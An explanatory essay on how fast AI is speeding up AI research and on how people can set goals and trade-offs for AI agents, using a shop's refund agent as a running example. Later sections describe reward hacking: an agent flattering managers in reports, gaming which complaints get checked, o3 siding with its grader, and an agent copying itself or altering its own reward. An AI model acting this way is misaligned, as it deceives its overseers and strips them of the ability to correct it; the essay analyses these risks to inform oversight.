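| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

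These figures are the best available, but they are hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had no decisive evidence of how much AI contributed, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. The scores may also exaggerate progress if Anthropic tuned its models to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could suggest steady progress with one sudden jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

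Researchers themselves must have sped up by more than a factor of two to double the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each normally supplied half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
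2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each. With no extra computing power, methods that improve 2 to 3 times as fast need 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work each month. This brings the estimate to about 10 times.

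Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, calls the result very uncertain. The result is close to the 12 times that some Anthropic staff suggested in informal polls, but METR gave those answers little weight because the staff had hardly thought about them.

So AI can already help a great deal in finding better methods, but people still direct the work. METR found that AI systems had yet to carry out major, high-impact training tasks on their own, and its index covers only checkable tasks. A later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

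### Will faster research keep getting faster?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system improves itself and each improved version is better at making further improvements. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, writes that this assumes models keep improving models in a closed loop, each round brings bigger gains than the last, and nothing slows the process down. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to break all three assumptions and progress to be more linear than exponential.

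One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. An agent can lower the prediction loss or raise one test score, but a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more useful to people. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model mustn't get worse at other things. The best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once, so building a good model is itself a task with several objectives.

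*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment that supports this. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' research. The agents coped with the engineering but did very badly at the rest of the research. They didn't use feedback well or start again when an approach had clearly failed.

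In response to the objection that choosing the right problem matters most, Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does all of this, each researcher can direct far more work, even if the models never learn to choose problems well. This is a good argument that research will speed up, but someone still has to choose the problems.

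Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. As a simple illustration, suppose every 1% improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement of g%. If g is 1, each gain produces another of the same size, so the loop sustains itself. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, g is between 0.1 and 0.2. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to another 1% to 2%, then 0.1% to 0.4%, and so on, for a total of about 11% to 12.5%.

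Naam still expects very fast progress and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He and Lambert both wrote before METR published its assessment. Naam argued partly that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration, and METR's estimate that the pace has doubled weakens that argument. It doesn't refute it, because the pace could double once and then hold steady. Lorica reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

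### Can AI get the data that real work requires?

A laboratory full of excellent AI researchers could still be short of things for its models to learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed's argument runs as follows:

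1. Models become good at the things they practise.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies don't have the data to practise on. The internet has plenty of writing about the work but few records of people doing it.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't supply the data, because it depends on how real people will react.
5. Models will therefore have to get it by working in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

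Todd thinks discovering more efficient learning algorithms could speed everything up. He adds that finding them is probably itself a checkable task, so it could take as little as a year.

A program could score learning algorithms on many tasks with known results. Each algorithm would learn from a few examples of each task, and the program would then test it on new examples. An AI agent could improve this score in the same way that it lowers prediction loss. It's unclear how much of Reed's argument would still hold for an algorithm improved this way.

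Reed cites the unevenness of models' abilities as evidence that practice in one area does not carry over easily to others. He also cites Mechanize, a training company that says its engineers spend about a week building each practice environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. AI companies would hardly need to pay for this work if practice carried over easily. The experiments on transfer in small models also support this view.

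If Todd is right, AI will still need practice, but it could need much less. R1-Zero needed millions of attempts to become good at maths, whereas a person can learn a lot from ten worked examples. If an algorithm closed even part of that gap, an AI could learn much more from a week's work by one engineer.

Reed compares training on the internet to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He finds that Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Programming is an exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, he argues, the internet has no comparable record of the work.

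A better algorithm would help where records are scarce, but it would still need some. Reed's claim that the relevant data often doesn't exist seems too strong for ordinary work. The refund shop has thousands of messages, decisions and later purchases, and a law firm has its old files, but AI companies can't see them. Reed partly accepts this when he says that organisations with such data have more power than they realise. For these jobs, the obstacle is getting access, which would be much easier if an algorithm needed only one shop's records rather than those of every shop in the country.

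Reed's strongest point, which he admits is more speculative, is about markets. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that people reveal what they want through what they buy, and that until they have chosen, the information doesn't exist anywhere for an AI system to find. He compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where he spends weeks planning his strategy and the other players make the plan useless within minutes.

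Todd's reply helps least here. Detecting a rise in retention from 50% to 52% takes about 20,000 customers and six months, and no algorithm could detect it reliably with yes-or-no results from only 100 customers. A better learner could make more use of other evidence, such as what customers wrote and what happened at similar shops, as an experienced shopkeeper would. But it would have to check its guesses against real customers.

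**Learning after release.** The AI researchers wouldn't have to prepare a model for every job in advance if they could build one that learned each job as it went along. Reed doubts that they could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This is also the main weakness in Todd's reply, because the test described above uses tasks with known results and so would favour algorithms that learn well from quick, clear answers. An algorithm that did best on this test might be able to learn geometry from ten examples but still draw the wrong conclusion from ten unhappy customers.

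Researchers should be able to make the test harder by including old business records, hiding the later results and seeing which algorithm predicts them best from the early ones. The test would then include delay and noise, but not how customers react to something no shop has tried.

Neither Reed nor Todd has an experiment that settles the question, and they could both be right about different kinds of work. Better learning algorithms might let models learn most office jobs within weeks of starting them, while tasks that depend on how a market or a patient changes over years would stay slow to learn. Anthropic, which expects rapid progress, also writes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

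### Why data doesn't settle trade-offs

Even if the shop had all the data it could want and knew exactly how each refund policy affects revenue and customer satisfaction, it would still have to choose a point on the Pareto front, because the records only show where the points are.

However, data can settle the trade-off if the shop wants satisfied customers only because they spend more later. An extra point of satisfaction that brings in $12 of later profit is worth up to $12 in refunds. Many business trade-offs are probably like this, and an AI system could work them out better than a manager relying on a hunch. The difficulty remains when people care about two things for their own sake, such as profit and treating customers fairly.

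Socher, in *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges*, gives an example from public policy. Socher, the head of the AI company you.com, worked on a project that used reinforcement learning to design taxes in a simulated economy. The goal was to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. With some invented figures, we can see how much depends on the formula:

| Taxes | Equality | Productivity | Equality × productivity | Equality² × productivity |
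|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 80 | 56 | 39 |
| High | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 49 |

Low taxes score best if the formula counts only productivity, medium taxes under Socher's formula, and high taxes if equality is squared. All three formulas use the same facts. A better simulation would make the figures more accurate, but it couldn't show whether equality should have the extra weight. Socher adds that the formula left out the environment, so the policy that scored best could have destroyed it.

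People can supply the missing judgement by writing rules, by letting an AI system infer their preferences from their choices, or by giving it feedback as it works.

### Writing rules

The shop could tell its agent to obey the law, never refund more than the price, and otherwise spend up to $20 per case to keep a customer happy. Managers can read, debate and change such rules. If a decision looks wrong, they can find the rule behind it.

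But rules have gaps, for the same reasons that contracts do. Socher imagines a company that tells an AI system to maximise the satisfaction scores at its call centre. The system might give $10,000 to every customer with a failed order, or send a million bots to fill in the survey. The company could ban both tactics, but only if it anticipated them. Socher expects a new profession, "reward engineering", to develop around finding such cases in advance.

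A capable model can fill many of the gaps itself. For example, it can infer from its training data that the company doesn't want bots in its survey. It is less useful for setting the $20 limit, because that data doesn't show whether this shop would rather spend $15 or $25.

### Inferring preferences from choices

The agent could instead study what the managers do. Suppose a manager refunds an $80 pair of shoes when the refund makes the customer 10 percentage points more likely to stay, but refuses when it adds only 5 points. The refund makes sense only if a loyal customer is worth at least $80 / 0.10 = $800, and the refusal only if the customer is worth no more than $80 / 0.05 = $1,600. So the manager seems to value a loyal customer at between $800 and $1,600, without having named a figure.

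This calculation assumes that the manager knows how well refunds work. Another manager might value a loyal customer at only $300 but believe that refunds are three times as effective as they are. That manager expects a gain of 30 points in the first case and 15 in the second, which makes the refund worth $90 and $45, and so makes the same decisions as the first manager.

The difference matters once the agent tries to do better than the manager. If a loyal customer is really worth $1,000 to the shop, the agent should keep giving the refund in the first case, but if the value is $300, the refund brings in only $30 and the agent should stop.

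Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that, in general, behaviour alone doesn't identify a person's preferences. People's actions depend on both what they want and how they make decisions, but an observer sees only the actions. In the extreme case, the manager might want to ruin the shop but always choose the option that serves this aim worst. That theory is absurd, but it predicts the same decisions as the theory that the manager wants the shop to do well and always picks the best option, so watching more decisions doesn't help. Choosing the simpler theory doesn't help either, because "picks the worst option" is about as simple as "picks the best option".

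To rule out the absurd theory, the agent needs assumptions about people, for example that they usually try to get what they want and make more mistakes when they are tired or badly informed. Language models have absorbed many such assumptions from human writing, and the agent can also ask the manager how much difference the refund is likely to make. Inference can therefore work quite well in practice. The proof excludes only an AI system that works out human values from behaviour alone, with no assumptions from people about what counts as a mistake.

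The agent would also have to decide whose choices to study. A generous manager and a strict one make different decisions, and averaging their decisions may produce a policy neither would accept.

### Rewards that users guide

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose combining measurement with feedback. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human writing, with rewards based on things the agent can measure in the world. The user decides which measurements matter. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

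The reward has two levels. A neural network combines the measurements into one number, which the agent learns to increase. The user occasionally says how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that its number better matches their answers. A little feedback can therefore guide a lot of learning. For example, if the fitness agent makes someone walk so much that they are exhausted, they complain, and the network gives sleep more weight.

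At the refund desk, the measurements could be revenue, complaints and repeat purchases. The managers would look at the results every month and say whether the balance was right, without needing to set any weights. This is a big improvement on a fixed weighted sum, because people can work out what balance they want by looking at actual results.

But the agent can also raise the managers' satisfaction without running the desk well. It might learn to write flattering monthly reports, or to settle the complaints of customers who are likely to contact a manager and ignore the rest. The feedback that is meant to correct the reward is then open to reward hacking itself. (OpenAI's o3 sided more with its supposed grader as training went on, so the worry isn't far-fetched.)

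The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that Silver and Sutton's plan leaves this problem unsolved. Developers currently deal with reward hacking by waiting for the agent to misbehave, then changing the reward or the environment and training again. Byrnes agrees that this works well today, but expects it to fail with far more capable agents, for two reasons:

- **The reward can be wrong.** Designers can fix this afterwards only if the damage is reversible and they notice it.
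- **The agent can learn the wrong goal from a good reward.** While planning, it relies on its own learned estimate of which plans are good. That estimate can be badly wrong about a plan unlike any it has tried. The reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or to change its own reward.

Byrnes is writing about future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Today's language models get much of theirs from human text, so the argument applies to them less directly. He guesses that a solution exists, though he says nobody has found one. For a refund agent that can only send messages and make small payments, monthly feedback would probably be good enough, because the shop can undo most of the agent's mistakes. The objection is much stronger for an agent that could stop people from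 giving feedback.

### Who gets to decide?

People may not need to write down many trade-offs by hand. After seeing enough of the managers' decisions, the agent could predict their judgment on a new case more consistently than they could give it themselves, at least when they are busy. It could also point out where they treat similar customers differently and ask which decision they prefer. If AI systems keep improving at this, hand-written weights may come to seem clumsy and outdated.

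It doesn't follow that the agent should have the final say. A lawyer usually knows better than the client how a trial will go, and may be able to predict whether the client will accept a settlement, but the client still decides because it's the client's case. Likewise, the shop's owners can decide to be more generous next year even if nothing in their past decisions suggested it. An agent that was only predicting their decisions would then be wrong, but one with authority over the policy could treat their change of mind as the mistake.

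Making an AI system more capable therefore doesn't settle whether it has the authority to set goals. Socher asks who gets to define what "solved" means when countries, and people within them, disagree about growth, equality and freedom. An AI system might predict every group's opinion perfectly and still have no right to choose between them. Socher wants shared frameworks for setting objectives, and industry-by-industry regulation where AI affects people's lives.

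An AI's ability does affect whether people can use their authority over it. Anthropic's engineers already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and nobody at the shop could read every refund decision. Suppose the agent answers 10,000 requests a day and the managers check 100 of them at random. If it starts treating one customer in 200 unfairly, the managers have about a 39% chance of seeing a case on a given day and a 92% chance within five days. Over those five days, it will treat about 250 customers unfairly.

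That may be acceptable for shoes, since the shop can apologise and refund the customer. It depends on the managers recognising unfair decisions and on the agent not learning which cases they check. The managers also need to be able to stop the agent and restore the old policy, whatever the agent predicts they will want.
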